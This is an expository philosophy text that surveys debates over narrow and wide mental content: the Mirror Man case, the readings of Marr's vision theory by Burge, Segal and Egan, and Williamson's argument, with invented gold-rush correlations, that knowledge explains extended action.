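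Most theories of narrow content go no further than this, since a scenario or a situation in the beaker table specifies a world, a person and a time. The Mirror Man example shows that these are not enough. The left half of Mirror Man's brain is a perfect mirror image of the right. A man called Kit stands on his left, and a wax figure that looks exactly like Kit stands on his right. Mirror Man thinks "Kit is human" with each half of his brain, and each thought is about the man or wax figure on that side. The thoughts are alike in every inner respect and occur in the same person at the same time, but only the one about the real man is true.

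One remedy is to let truth depend on which thought we are considering. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne grant that this works, but say that it makes the theory too easy to satisfy, because we could then assign the same content to all thoughts and attribute every difference in truth to the circumstances. They also argue that narrow content cannot explain rationality. Mirror Man's thought on the left has a logical connection with itself that it does not have with the thought on the right. Since the two thoughts have the same narrow content, that content cannot explain the difference.

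Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the argument a formidable stumbling-block for internalists, who have replied in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hattiangadi (2019) suggests in *In Defence of Narrow Content* that the halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples which this reply does not cover. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways to interpret the case and argues that it does not refute internalism on any of them.

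In *Narrow Content*, his review of the book, Chalmers accepts that the Mirror Man case refutes theories that use only a world, a person and a time. But he denies that the case has much to do with what is inside the head. Suppose Mirror Man lives in a symmetrical galaxy with two human Kits, and someone outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. Mirror Man thinks of each that Kit is being observed, and only one thought is true. By the same reasoning, what he thinks would depend on something beyond the galaxy. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the contents differ because the thoughts are about two different people, however similar those people are.

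Content may depend on particular things as well as on their properties, and those things may be inside the head. For example, Mirror Man's thought on the left could be that the cause of *this* experience is human, where "this" refers to an experience in the left half of his brain. The thought on the right would refer to a different experience. Neither content depends on his surroundings. Chalmers concedes that twins would not share such contents, since each has his own experiences, but he thinks the view is "internalist enough to be interesting".

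Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, defend the same kind of view. They complain that the book leaves out the most important requirement, that a thought must really represent the content we assign to it. Assigning the same content to every thought fails this test, so internalism is not trivial after all. The requirement does not explain what makes a thought represent one thing rather than another. Bourget and Mendelovici think conscious experience does this. Others who hold this view, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, argue that a brain in a vat with your experiences would share many of your thoughts. This is more plausible for thoughts about how things look than for beliefs about arthritis or molybdenum. Some philosophers also deny that experience depends only on what is inside the head.

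Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's attack on narrow content is stronger than they realised. He sees no good reason to believe in thoughts as separate items inside a person. On his view, believing that snow is white is a condition of the whole person. If he is right, nobody can answer the Mirror Man case by letting truth depend on the individual thought.

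The book says little about whether narrow content explains behaviour, and Mirror Man does not settle that question. If he is symmetrical throughout, and the man and the wax figure look the same to him, he will hold out both hands at once. We can explain these movements without distinguishing his thought about the man from his thought about the wax figure. A content that the two thoughts share would be enough, even if we could not tell from it which thought is true. Chalmers's revised contents are more of a problem for a psychologist who wants twins to share a content. But Oscar and his twin would differ only in the way that Sam and Misha do when each thinks that he himself is ill, and a psychologist can group such thoughts by their common pattern.

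### Fodor changes his mind

By *The Elm and the Expert* (1995), Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. There is a good case for giving it up. Psychologists have never encountered a pair of Twin Earth counterparts, and everyone they study lives on Earth, where the liquid in lakes is H2O. If nobody lives on Twin Earth, a law about people who want water will not fail because of how it would classify people there. Cases like Pierre's do occur, but psychologists could treat them as exceptions, since the laws of psychology already have exceptions.

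This case is weakest where people fail to recognise something they know, as Oedipus failed to recognise his mother. Such failures are common, so calling them all exceptions is unsatisfying. But an externalist can also distinguish ways of thinking about the same thing. Fodor could do so by the form of inner sentences, without giving those sentences a second, narrow content.

Every theory of narrow content has serious difficulties, though Chalmers's comes closest to describing what twins have in common. If Fodor was right to give up narrow content, psychologists should be able to use wide content alone to explain what people see and do. Whether they already do so depends on how their theories classify mental states.

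## Does the science of vision classify mental states widely or narrowly?

Both sides have tested their views on the theory of vision that David Marr, a British neuroscientist, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. His book *Vision* appeared in 1982, two years after he died. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge urged philosophers to look at what psychologists do instead of deciding in advance what they must do. Marr's theory was a good test case because it was detailed and successful. It was also computational, the kind of theory Fodor expected to be narrow.

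Burge began with the fact that psychologists, like everybody else, describe beliefs with clauses such as "that water is wet", whose contents are wide. But the wording of a report is weak evidence of how a theory classifies the state it reports. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* discusses the philosopher Brian Loar's example of a diary that may come from Earth or from Twin Earth. In one entry, the writer decides not to swim because the water is too rough. We can explain her decision without knowing which planet she lived on, even though our explanation uses the word "water". A theory of vision is better evidence because it introduces its own states, and we can check how it defines them.

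### What Marr's theory explains

Light falls on each retina in a flat pattern, but we see solid objects at various distances. Marr wanted to explain how the brain gets from the pattern to the objects. He thought an explanation needs three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The theory of the computation states what the device works out and why this suits its task. A cash register adds, and addition suits a shop because the order of the goods should not change the bill. The algorithmic level gives a procedure, such as using Arabic numerals and carrying when a column exceeds nine. The hardware level describes the machinery, which may be cogs, circuits or nerve cells.

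In Marr's account, vision builds a series of representations. The primal sketch records where the brightness of the image changes and groups these changes into lines and blobs. The 2.5-D sketch records how far each visible surface is from the viewer and which way it slopes. The final representation describes the three-dimensional shapes of objects, so that the viewer can recognise them.

Let *I*(*x*, *y*) be the brightness at each point of the image. In the first step, the retina blurs the image by averaging each point with its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve *G*. It then measures how the rate of change of brightness is itself changing, written ∇². The result, ∇²*G* ∗ *I*(*x*, *y*), passes through zero where the brightness changes suddenly, and Marr called these places zero-crossings. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that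 Marr accepted this formula as an adequate description of what the retina does, although it refers to nothing outside the eye.

The image does not contain enough information to settle what is in front of the viewer. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Marr proposed that the visual system uses methods that succeed only if certain general facts about the world hold. One such fact is that the causes of changes in brightness, such as creases, shadows and the boundaries of objects, each have a definite location and are not spread out like waves. The visual system filters the image at several widths. Francescotti (1991) explains in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision* that, because the causes are localised, zero-crossings that coincide at different widths probably have a single cause in the world.

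Another assumption is that most things are rigid. Marr's student Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to fix their arrangement in space if they belong to a rigid body. In a world made of jelly, a visual system that relied on this theorem would often get shapes wrong.

### Distance from two images

The two eyes see the world from slightly different positions, and the brain can use the difference to work out distance. To keep the geometry simple, treat each eye as a pinhole camera pointing straight ahead. Let *f* be the distance from the pinhole to the retina, *B* the distance between the eyes and *Z* the distance to an object. If the object is *X* to the right of the left eye's line of sight, it is *X* − *B* to the right of the right eye's. By similar triangles, its image is *fX*/*Z* from the centre of the left retina and *f*(*X* − *B*)/*Z*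 from the centre of the right one. The difference between these two positions is the disparity, *d*:

*d* = *fB*/*Z*, and so *Z* = *fB*/*d*

With *f* = 17 mm, *B* = 65 mm and *d* = 0.5 mm, the distance is 17 × 65 / 0.5 = 2,210 mm, or about 2.2 metres. Halving the disparity doubles the distance. (Real eyes turn inwards to look at nearby things, which complicates the formula.)

Before the brain can use the formula, it has to work out which point in one image matches which point in the other. If each image contains ten identical dots, there are 100 possible pairs and at most ten correct ones. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio relied on two more facts about the world. Each point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth, so neighbouring points are usually at similar distances. These facts rule out most false matches.

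Suppose the same visual system is in a world where light travels along curved paths, a case Egan (1999) considers in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*. When the disparity is 0.5 mm, the system still divides 1,105 by 0.5 and gets 2,210. But the object may be three metres away, so the number is no longer its distance in millimetres. The state that carries the number might represent the wrong distance, something else, or nothing at all, depending on what gives the state its content.

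### Shadows and cracks

In *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, Morton (1993) traces Burge's argument to two claims about Marr's theory. The first is that the visual system relies on regularities in its normal surroundings, such as the rigidity of objects. The second is that the theory is meant to explain why we usually see things correctly, so it gives visual states contents that are true in normal conditions.

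Burge then imagines a woman who often sees thin shadows and sees them as shadows. Occasionally she mistakes a crack of the same size for a shadow, because it affects her eyes in the same way. These marks are too small to make much difference to her survival. If she had lived where there were no such shadows and cracks had always produced those effects on her eyes, her body could have had exactly the same physical history, though the laws of optics might have to be different there. Burge holds that her visual state would then have correctly represented a crack. The same inner state therefore has different contents in the two worlds. If Marr's theory classifies visual states by their contents, it classifies them widely.

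Francescotti objects that facts about the surroundings may be evidence of what a state represents without helping to determine it. He imagines psychologists studying an unfamiliar species who are convinced that twins share all their contents. They would still have to find out which things the animals detect reliably, since they have no better evidence of what the animals see. They could also appeal to the surroundings to explain why the animals' vision works. So the many references to the world in Marr's theory do not show that it classifies mental states widely.

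Francescotti agrees that the theory treats human vision as mostly accurate, but he takes this to be a claim about typical people. A person in the wrong surroundings might see cracks as shadows all her life. This is a good answer when only one person is out of place, but it is less convincing for a whole population that has always lived among cracks, because it is hard to see why anyone studying them would say they see shadows.

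Morton thinks Burge's conclusion is consistent with Marr's theory, but he finds Burge's examples unconvincing and admits that better ones are hard to imagine. A convincing example would need a difference in what normally causes a visual state without any difference in the body, and most differences that matter to an animal would eventually affect its body.

### Could the state represent both?

Segal replied in *Seeing What is not There* (1989) that the woman's visual state represents the same thing in both worlds, a thin dark mark that may be a crack or a shadow. He called such a mark a "crackdow". In his view, what a state represents at one stage of vision depends closely on how the next stage uses it. If the later stages treat cracks and shadows alike, there is no reason to give the state a more specific content. The woman then makes no mistake when she looks at a crack, because a crack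 is a crackdow.

Some of Marr's own descriptions fit this proposal. In his theory, structures called edges can result from a change in depth, surface slope, lighting or how much light a surface reflects. According to Egan's 1999 paper, Marr took an edge to represent one or other of these changes. (In 1992 she had said that the theory leaves edges uninterpreted.) But she argues that even this content is wide, because the list includes only what causes edges in our normal surroundings.

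Segal's content is narrow only if it covers the normal causes of the state in every world where the woman might have a twin. In a third world those causes might be hairs, and in a fourth they might be some trick of the light. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* objects that the content would become a long list of alternatives, which could explain nothing beyond what a description of the image could explain. Segal can avoid the list by saying that the state represents a thin dark mark, whatever its cause. That is plausible for cracks and shadows, but for the state that carries the number 2,210, it is harder to think of anything that would be present both in our world and in every world where light bends.

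### Egan's two descriptions

Burge and Segal both assume that Marr's theory classifies visual states by what they represent. Egan denies this. On her view, the theory classifies them by the mathematical function the visual system computes and the procedure it uses. Contents belong to an interpretation, which pairs the system's states with things in the world.

Morton gives the standard account of how a computation and an interpretation fit together. Suppose that a physical process *P* turns each state *c* of a device into another state. Let *I*(*c*) be what the state *c* stands for. The device computes a function *F* if, for every such state,

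*I*(*P*(*c*)) = *F*(*I*(*c*))

In the distance example, the process turns a state of the visual system that stands for a disparity of 0.5 mm into one that stands for a distance of 2,210 mm. The function *F* divides 1,105 by the disparity. If any interpretation were allowed, every physical system would compute every function. For instance, we could call a wall an adding machine by doing each sum ourselves and then picking a state of the wall to stand for the answer. Egan excludes such cases by requiring that a device's states track what they stand for fairly directly.

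Egan argues that two devices that compute the same mathematical function by the same procedure are computationally the same, wherever they are. In a world where light bends, the visual system would do the same arithmetic, although its results would not stand for distances. The theory is therefore individualistic. But the questions that lead people to study vision are about the world, such as how we see that a wall is two metres away. The number 2,210 could answer this question only if it stood for a distance. Egan thinks the contents psychologists assign will usually be wide, because wide contents connect the mathematics with the task the theory is meant to explain. She compares them to the models physicists use to make a formal theory easier to understand, such as James Clerk Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes.

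Peacocke claims that states without content cannot explain states that have it. If so, arithmetic alone cannot explain why a person comes to see something as two metres away. He proposed instead that some computation is content-involving, meaning that the procedure derives the content of one state from the contents of earlier ones. Egan replies that he never gives a clear account of such a procedure. She also rejects his claim about what can explain content, because scientists often explain a property by things that lack it. She hopes they will eventually explain representation this way too.

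Morton objects instead that facts about the surroundings belong to the theory itself. Marr's theory of the computation has to show that a certain function is enough to extract the information a viewer needs, and explain under what conditions it does so and why those conditions usually hold. This is a fair description of what Marr did, since the reason for dividing 1,105 by the disparity depends on light travelling in straight lines. Egan can agree that a full explanation of seeing must mention how light travels, but still say that the machinery would be the same if light travelled differently.

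Morton's view is a compromise. Psychologists may interpret the same machinery differently in different surroundings, and so have two theories of it. But within one theory, the same physical state must always have the same content. Otherwise psychologists could explain away any mistake by changing what the state represents. This is close to Egan's position, and the two differ largely over whether an interpretation counts as part of a theory.

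### Moving a visual system

The three readings differ about what happens if somebody moves the woman overnight, with her body unchanged, from the world with shadows to the world with cracks. They also differ about a twin who has always lived in the world with cracks.

| | The woman, newly moved | Her twin, who has always lived there |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | Sees cracks as shadows, wrongly | Sees cracks as cracks, correctly |
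| Segal | Sees crackdows, correctly | Sees crackdows, correctly |
| Egan | Computes the same function as before; what her states represent depends on the interpretation | Computes the same function; a theory suited to that world would probably interpret her states as being about cracks |

No experiment on the woman's movements could decide between these readings, since they all predict the same movements. They differ on when she is wrong. In 1991 Egan argued that, on Burge's account, the correct theory of the woman's vision would change when she moved to new surroundings, which seems implausible. This is a little unfair to Burge, who thinks that contents depend on a state's normal causes, which one night among cracks does not change. The objection is stronger when applied to the twin, because Burge has to classify her states differently from the woman's although the machinery is the same.

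Suppose we move a man to the world where light bends. He reaches for a cup that is further away than it would be at home for the same disparity, and his hand stops short. Burge can say that he saw the cup as nearer than it was. Egan can describe mathematically what his brain worked out, but she has to interpret the result to call it an error about distance. She has a reason to keep the old interpretation here, because it explains why his vision served him well at home and fails him now.

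Egan also discusses an example by the philosopher Martin Davies about moving one part of a visual system. The part, called the "visex", works out depth from the difference between the images in the two eyes. Another creature has a physically identical component in its hearing system, the "audex", that works out some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two components, both creatures would behave exactly as before. Davies used the example against individualism, but Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational device, although one represents depth and the other sounds.

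It follows that the states in a computational theory of vision are not essentially visual, which some critics considered a fatal objection. Egan accepts this, because a narrower classification lets a theory cover more cases. But we can't learn what a creature can perceive from a description that fits both seeing and hearing. Egan agrees that psychologists need contents for that, and says generality is only one of the things they want from a theory.

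### Burge, Shea and Egan since 2010

Burge's later work depends less on imaginary worlds. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguished perception from the mere registering of stimulation. A plate casts a narrower image on the retina when we tilt it, but we still see it as round. Burge calls this kind of ability a perceptual constancy, and he thinks psychologists explain it using states that represent features of the world, such as shape and distance. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes him as saying that the natures of many mental states "constitutively depend" on relations to a subject matter beyond the individual. He developed the account further in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022).

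Constancies give Burge a better reply to Segal than the cracks did. Many different pairs of retinal images can lead a person to see something as two metres away, and they share the distance they normally indicate. However, Egan could say that they also share the number that the visual system computes from them. A review of Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the further worry that he relies too much on vision and overlooks what is distinctive about the other senses.

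The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more detailed account of where contents come from in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He thinks contents explain why an organism succeeds or fails at its tasks. An outcome counts as one of these tasks only if the organism can produce it in a range of circumstances and a past process, such as evolution or learning, helps explain why it does so. A state gets its content from a relation to the world that the organism uses in carrying out the task. For example, a state in the visual system may represent distance because it varies with distance and this variation helps the person reach things.

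On Shea's account, the man who reached for the cup would at first still represent the distances he represented at home, and he would be wrong. If he learned to reach accurately, the contents of his states could change. A replica of him made this morning would have no such history, so at first its states would have no contents of this kind. Shea therefore agrees with Burge that contents are wide. But his account seems to help little with the example of the cracks, because Burge supposed that they hardly matter to the woman. If nothing she does depends on whether a mark is a crack or a shadow, her successes give us no reason to say that she represents one rather than the other. Burge would not settle the matter this way, since he denies that accuracy is a kind of practical success. An animal can survive, for example, because it flees from harmless shadows.

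Egan still holds that mental states do not have their contents essentially, so the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she adds that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it represents. She thinks people attribute contents for practical reasons, and *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* describes these attributions as a "gloss" that aids explanation. She now applies this account to everyday talk of beliefs as well as to the science of vision. According to Orlandi's *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), Egan offers the account as an alternative both to realism about representation and to fictionalism, the view that representations are a useful fiction.

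Egan remains a realist about vehicles, the physical states to which psychologists assign contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call realism about vehicles and pragmatism about contents "uneasy bedfellows". One obvious source of unease is that psychologists often pick out which of the brain's countless states matter by finding what those states respond to in the world. Egan can reply that this is only how psychologists find the states, and that the mathematics defines what the states are.

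If she is right, the choice of content depends on what we want to explain, but some contents are still better than others. The man's hand stopped short of the cup, and his distance from the cup explains why he missed it, but the cup's three-metre distance from a lamp does not. Psychologists who want to explain whether people reach what they are reaching for therefore have a reason to use wide contents, even if the machinery of vision is narrow.

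## Do states that involve the world explain action better than inner states do?

The argument that a complete inner state screens off everything outside the head was about a person's next movement, such as reaching for a cup, which takes about a second. Most of the actions we want to explain, such as a journey, a search or an interview, take longer, and outside events can interfere at many points before they are finished. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2002, first published 2000), Timothy Williamson argues that a longer action is often better explained by a state that links the agent to the world. His main example is knowledge.

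Stich had dismissed knowledge as a hybrid of a belief and some further fact, and many philosophers who accepted wide contents agreed with him. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, a chapter of the same book, claims instead that knowing is a mental state in its own right, one that a person is in exactly when he knows a given thing. Like most philosophers, he assumes that people who know something also believe it. But he thinks that true belief is only a belief combined with an outside fact, like believing that it is raining while Rome burns, which nobody would call a state of mind. To support his view that knowledge is not such a combination, he cites philosophers' long failure to define it as true belief plus something else.

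In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) describes this as a second wave of externalism. Putnam and Burge varied what a person believes without changing anything inside the person. Williamson keeps the content of the belief fixed and varies whether the person knows it to be true.

### The burglar

A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although staying longer makes him more likely to be caught. Williamson suggests that he stays because he knows there is a diamond in the house. Saying only that he has a true belief that there is one explains his behaviour less well. Somebody might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would then have been true, but he would probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and left. Knowledge cannot rest on a false premise in this way, so a burglar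 who knows is more likely to search all night than one who merely has a true belief.

Williamson finds the same idea in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks why knowing the road to Larissa is better than having a true belief about it, since either will get you there. Suppose a traveller is on the right road only because of two mistakes that cancel out. He thinks Larissa is due north and that the road runs north. When the sun rises in an unexpected place, he realises that the road runs south and gives up his true belief that it leads to Larissa.

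We could try to repair the explanation by adding that the burglar's true belief does not rest on anything false. But the study might contain a letter in which someone wrongly claims that the owner has sold the diamond. Williamson holds that such misleading evidence can prevent the burglar from knowing even before he finds the letter, and if he finds it, he will leave. We could add that he holds his belief stubbornly, but people often know things without being stubborn about them. For any proposed substitute for knowledge, Williamson looks for a case in which the difference affects what happens. He admits that he can't prove this strategy will always work.

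A blog post, *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?* (2008), objects that this assumes what Williamson needs to show, because two states can differ without differing in their effects. Many philosophers, including Williamson, think that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the owner tossed a coin that evening to decide whether to take the diamond to the bank, and the diamond stayed in the drawer. By this standard the burglar may not know that it is there, but it is hard to see why the coin toss should shorten his search. A reader replied that an insecure belief must be insecure for some particular reason, and that most such reasons could make a causal difference. The coin toss seems to be an exception, so it counts against the claim that nothing could ever substitute for knowledge, though knowledge may still explain more than true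 belief does in ordinary cases.

An individualist can also object that the burglar who was told the diamond was under the bed has different beliefs from the one who knew it was in the house, so what is in his head can explain why he left early. *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) makes a fairer comparison by giving the burglar who knew an exact duplicate, whose belief is false because of a wildly improbable quantum event. The duplicate does not know that there is a diamond in the house, but he is just as convinced and behaves in the same way.

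Williamson can accept this, because he claims only that people who know tend to persist longer, and freak events hardly affect a tendency. The letter is also a better example for him than the bed. Two burglars could be exactly alike when they enter two houses, only one of which contains the letter, and then stay for different lengths of time.

### Actions that take time

Two thirsty travellers could be in the same internal state even though one sees water and the other sees a mirage. Their next movements will be the same, but only the first is likely to be drinking soon. Williamson points out that this is true even if we describe drinking narrowly, as bodily movements, because the traveller who walks towards the mirage will find nothing to swallow.

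Seeing water helps to predict what a man will do later because it is a link to the water that usually lasts. He can keep the water in sight and correct his path as he approaches. The second traveller would lack this link even if his mirage happened to appear exactly where there was hidden water. Once he started to walk, nothing would maintain the match between what he seemed to see and what was there.

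An individualist can divide the walk into short steps and explain each one by the traveller's inner state just before it, including any new visual input. Williamson replies that these explanations, even taken together, may leave out what we wanted to know. If a man goes for a walk because he wants exercise, his state just before the fortieth step may have nothing to do with exercise. Napoleon planned the invasion of Russia for months, so nobody who asks why he invaded wants to know about his state a moment before the invasion.

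Williamson (2015), in *Knowledge and belief*, gives the example of a reporter who decides to interview a politician about a scandal, drives to his house and knocks. As her hand nears the door, the states that directly cause its movement are about knocking, but the reasoning that gave the visit its point happened earlier. If she knew when she set out that he was at home, she is more likely to keep trying when nobody answers than if she merely believed it, and so more likely to get her interview. Williamson agrees that mere belief resembles knowledge in its immediate effects on action, but argues that their later effects differ.

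### Splitting a state in two

The individualist explained Oscar's drinking by a narrow state and a separate fact about the world, the water in his glass. Williamson argues that most ordinary mental conditions cannot be split in two this way. He uses "condition" to mean something that holds or fails to hold of a person at a time, such as knowing that it is raining. A condition is narrow if it depends only on the person's internal physical state, and environmental if it depends only on the physical state of everything else. It is composite if it consists of one narrow condition and one environmental condition joined by "and", and prime otherwise.

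To test whether a condition is prime, we find two cases in which it holds and construct a mixed case, in which the person is internally just as he was in the first and his surroundings are just as they were in the second. If the condition fails in the mixed case, it is prime.

In one of Williamson's examples, Smith and Brown both correctly tell a voter that officials rigged an election. Only one of the men is trustworthy. The voter trusts only one of them and has no other source.

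| | Whom she trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith case | Smith | Smith | Yes |
| Brown case | Brown | Brown | Yes |
| Mixed case | Smith | Brown | No |

Suppose that her knowledge were composite, made up of a narrow condition N and an environmental condition E.

1. She knows in the Smith case, so N holds there. She is exactly the same inside in the mixed case, so N holds there too.
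2. She knows in the Brown case, so E holds there. Her surroundings are exactly the same in the mixed case, so E holds there too.
3. N and E therefore both hold in the mixed case, so she should know in that case.
4. But she does not know in that case, so her knowledge is not composite.

Williamson compares this with colours and shapes. If a property just combines a condition on colour with a condition on shape, and a black ball and a white cube both have it, then a black cube must have it too.

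The test assumes that we can combine any inner state with any surroundings, which the laws of nature may not always allow. Williamson answers that Fodor's cross-context test needs the same assumption, since applying it means working out what an inner state from one context would do in another. He also thinks that prime conditions are not peculiar to the mind. For example, whether a ship is at anchor depends on how the ship and the seabed are connected, and affects whether the ship drifts.

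Ruben (2020), in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, argues that the test confuses the details of the cases with the content of the conditions. If the condition is general (the voter knows something by testimony), its parts should be general too and will contain nothing about Smith or Brown to recombine. If the condition is specific (she knows it from Smith), the two cases don't share it, because knowing it from Brown is a different condition.

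Ruben also discusses an example by Adam Leite. Driving lawfully means driving on a certain side of the road in a place where the law requires that side, and Ruben thinks this condition is obviously made of simpler ones. Yet driving on the right is lawful in the United States but not in Britain, where driving on the left is lawful. Lawful driving therefore seems to be prime by this test, and Ruben concludes that the test must be faulty.

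However, the proof above does not depend on what N and E are about, so they need not mention Smith or Brown. N only has to be the same whenever the voter's internal state is the same, and E only has to be the same whenever her surroundings are. Lawful driving also counts as prime on Williamson's definition, because it requires a match between the driver and the law. According to Ruben, Leite accepted that the test worked in his example but denied that it could show whether knowing is a complex state. This objection is better because a condition can be prime and still have parts.

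Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, develop this point for belief. On a theory like Fodor's, to believe that tigers growl is to have a mental representation that means that tigers growl. Having the representation is inner, but what it means may depend on the world. We can't vary the two independently, because both must concern the same representation. Belief can therefore be prime and still have an inner part that causes action. Magnus and Cohen conclude that Williamson has won at best a Pyrrhic victory.

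Williamson anticipated this reply. He grants that a prime condition may be a complicated function of narrow and environmental conditions, but he thinks the narrow part will explain little by itself. In the voter's case, the narrow part is that she trusts Smith or trusts Brown, and the environmental part is that Smith or Brown is trustworthy. Both are true in the mixed case, where she trusts the man who is untrustworthy. She may discover this and stop believing that officials rigged the election. To predict whether she will join a protest next month, we should group the Smith case with the Brown case and exclude the mixed case, which no composite condition can do.

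We could instead describe the voter's inner state and her surroundings in complete detail, which would settle whether she knows and perhaps also what she will do. Williamson objects that this explanation is too specific. If a bus kills a man, we don't explain his death better by adding that the bus was red. In his schematic example, a very specific condition guarantees an action, but the correlation between them is only 1/3 because people often perform the action when the condition is absent. Knowledge does not guarantee the action, but the correlation between them is 3/5. Yablo made a similar point when he said that the pigeon pecked because the patch was red and not because it was scarlet.

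### An invented gold rush

In an invented example, an honest surveyor sells maps of the local goldfields to 60 people in one town, who come to know where gold lies. In another town, 40 people buy maps from a swindler, whose maps look the same but mark the gold at random. By luck, 20 of these buyers come to believe correctly that there is gold in a certain field, and the other 20 are wrong. A further 100 people have no map and no belief about where gold lies. Everybody with a map digs, and nobody else does.

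| | People | Dig | Find gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know where gold lies | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Are right by luck | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Are wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Have no view | 100 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the people who know are unlucky, because their shafts flood. Most of those who are right by luck notice that other details on their maps are wrong, lose faith and stop digging too soon. Two people without maps pick up nuggets from a stream.

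Williamson measures how well one condition goes with another by the standard correlation coefficient. For two conditions A and B that either hold or don't, statisticians call it phi:

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

The correlation is 1 if the two conditions always occur together, and 0 if they are unrelated. Let A be finding gold and B be knowing where gold lies. Of the 200 people, 61 find gold, 60 know where it lies and 54 do both, so P(A) = 0.305, P(B) = 0.3 and P(A and B) = 0.27. The numerator is 0.27 − 0.0915 = 0.1785 and the denominator is about 0.211, which gives a correlation of about 0.85. We can work out the other correlations in the same way.

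| | Correlation with finding gold | Correlation with digging |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| True belief | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Belief | 0.62 | 1.00 |

"Belief" here means the inner state. This is a simplification, since Burge would say that a belief about gold has wide content, but everyone in the example lives on one planet and uses the word "gold" in the same way. The buyers in the two towns have maps that look alike and are equally confident, so those who know and those who don't have the same inner states, as far as digging is concerned.

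Belief perfectly explains who digs, while knowledge explains it much less well because 40 people dig without knowing. Knowledge is the best of the three at explaining who finds gold. Which kind of state we should mention therefore depends on what we want to explain.

Individualists could accept these figures and say that psychology should explain only the digging. But the diggers were trying to find gold, and we often describe what people do in such terms when we explain it. Williamson thinks that we normally describe behaviour in terms of outside things, as when we ask why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window. He accepts that action often correlates better with belief, or with true belief, than with knowledge, but claims that it does not always do so.

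We may also want to explain a person's reason for acting. If a thirsty woman knew that a glass contained water, we can say that she drank from it because it contained water. If the glass contained gin, we can say only that she drank because she believed it contained water. In his 2015 essay, Williamson argues that people can act on a fact only if they know it, and that someone who merely believes something acts as if it were a known fact. An individualist can reply that both explanations describe the same deliberation, and that the difference is whether it went well. Williamson's argument will therefore persuade only those who already think that a person's reasons are facts about the world.

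### Would a belief that lasts do as well?

In another of Williamson's examples, you see a visitor coming to your door and decide not to answer his knock. If he knows you are in, he will probably take offence. If he merely has a true belief that you are in, he may decide he was mistaken and go away without a grudge.

Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge may explain the visitor's reaction better than mere true belief, because a moment's reflection can expose a bad inference. They doubt that anyone can tell whether the advantage is large enough to matter. They mainly reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his reaction as well as knowledge does. If he goes on believing that you are in, he will take offence, whether or not he ever knew it. Williamson can't answer that such a belief is simply knowledge, since he denies that we can analyse knowledge in these terms.

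They say the same about Williamson's example of a criminal who hunts down everyone who knows that he shot a policeman. A witness whose belief will stand up in court is just as dangerous to him whether or not that belief is knowledge.

To apply this rival to the gold rush, suppose that all 60 people who know keep their beliefs, and that of the 20 who are right by luck, only the five who find gold keep theirs. A true belief that lasts then has a correlation of about 0.91 with finding gold, compared with 0.85 for knowledge. This is a strong result for Magnus and Cohen, although their account has the advantage of using information about what happens after the digging starts. To the objection that an explanation should not rely on later events, they reply that the belief survives before the visitor takes offence, and that whatever makes it last must already be present when he arrives.

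But those present factors need not all be inside the person's head. Whether the burglar's belief lasts the night depends partly on whether there is a misleading letter in the study. Two diggers with equally convincing maps may differ in how long they believe them because only one map is accurate. So the rival to knowledge is also a wide state. If Magnus and Cohen are right, we can explain these actions without mentioning knowledge, but we still need to mention how a belief is connected with the world.

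Another explanation of the burglar's long search uses only his beliefs during the night. He kept searching because he kept believing there was a diamond to find. If he had known there was a diamond at the start but forgotten it at midnight, he would have gone home. His beliefs during the search therefore seem to explain it better than anything he knew when he came in.

Somebody watching the burglar climb through the window cannot use this explanation to predict how long he will stay. Williamson's explanation is better if we consider only the facts before the search. But that does not show that knowledge is a state of mind. The absence of misleading letters also helps to predict how long the burglar will stay, and nobody thinks that this is a state of his mind. Williamson's best response is probably that the burglar's beliefs at three in the morning explain what he does then, but we also want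 to know why he kept believing for so long.

Molyneux (2007), in *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, uses cases like Twin Earth to argue, against Williamson, that wide mental states are causally inert. A twin version of the gold rush shows how far such cases could undermine Williamson's view. Suppose the same 200 people live on a planet where the yellow metal is not gold but looks and behaves just like it. Their surveyor is equally honest, and 54 of the 60 people who know where the metal lies find it. All the correlations are the same. If Putnam and Burge are right, the people on the two planets have beliefs about different metals, but this difference doesn't explain who succeeds. Success still depends on whether a digger has the right link to the ground, in this case through a map. Some philosophers would count the map itself as part of the digger's mind.

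## Can tools and surroundings be part of what explains behaviour?

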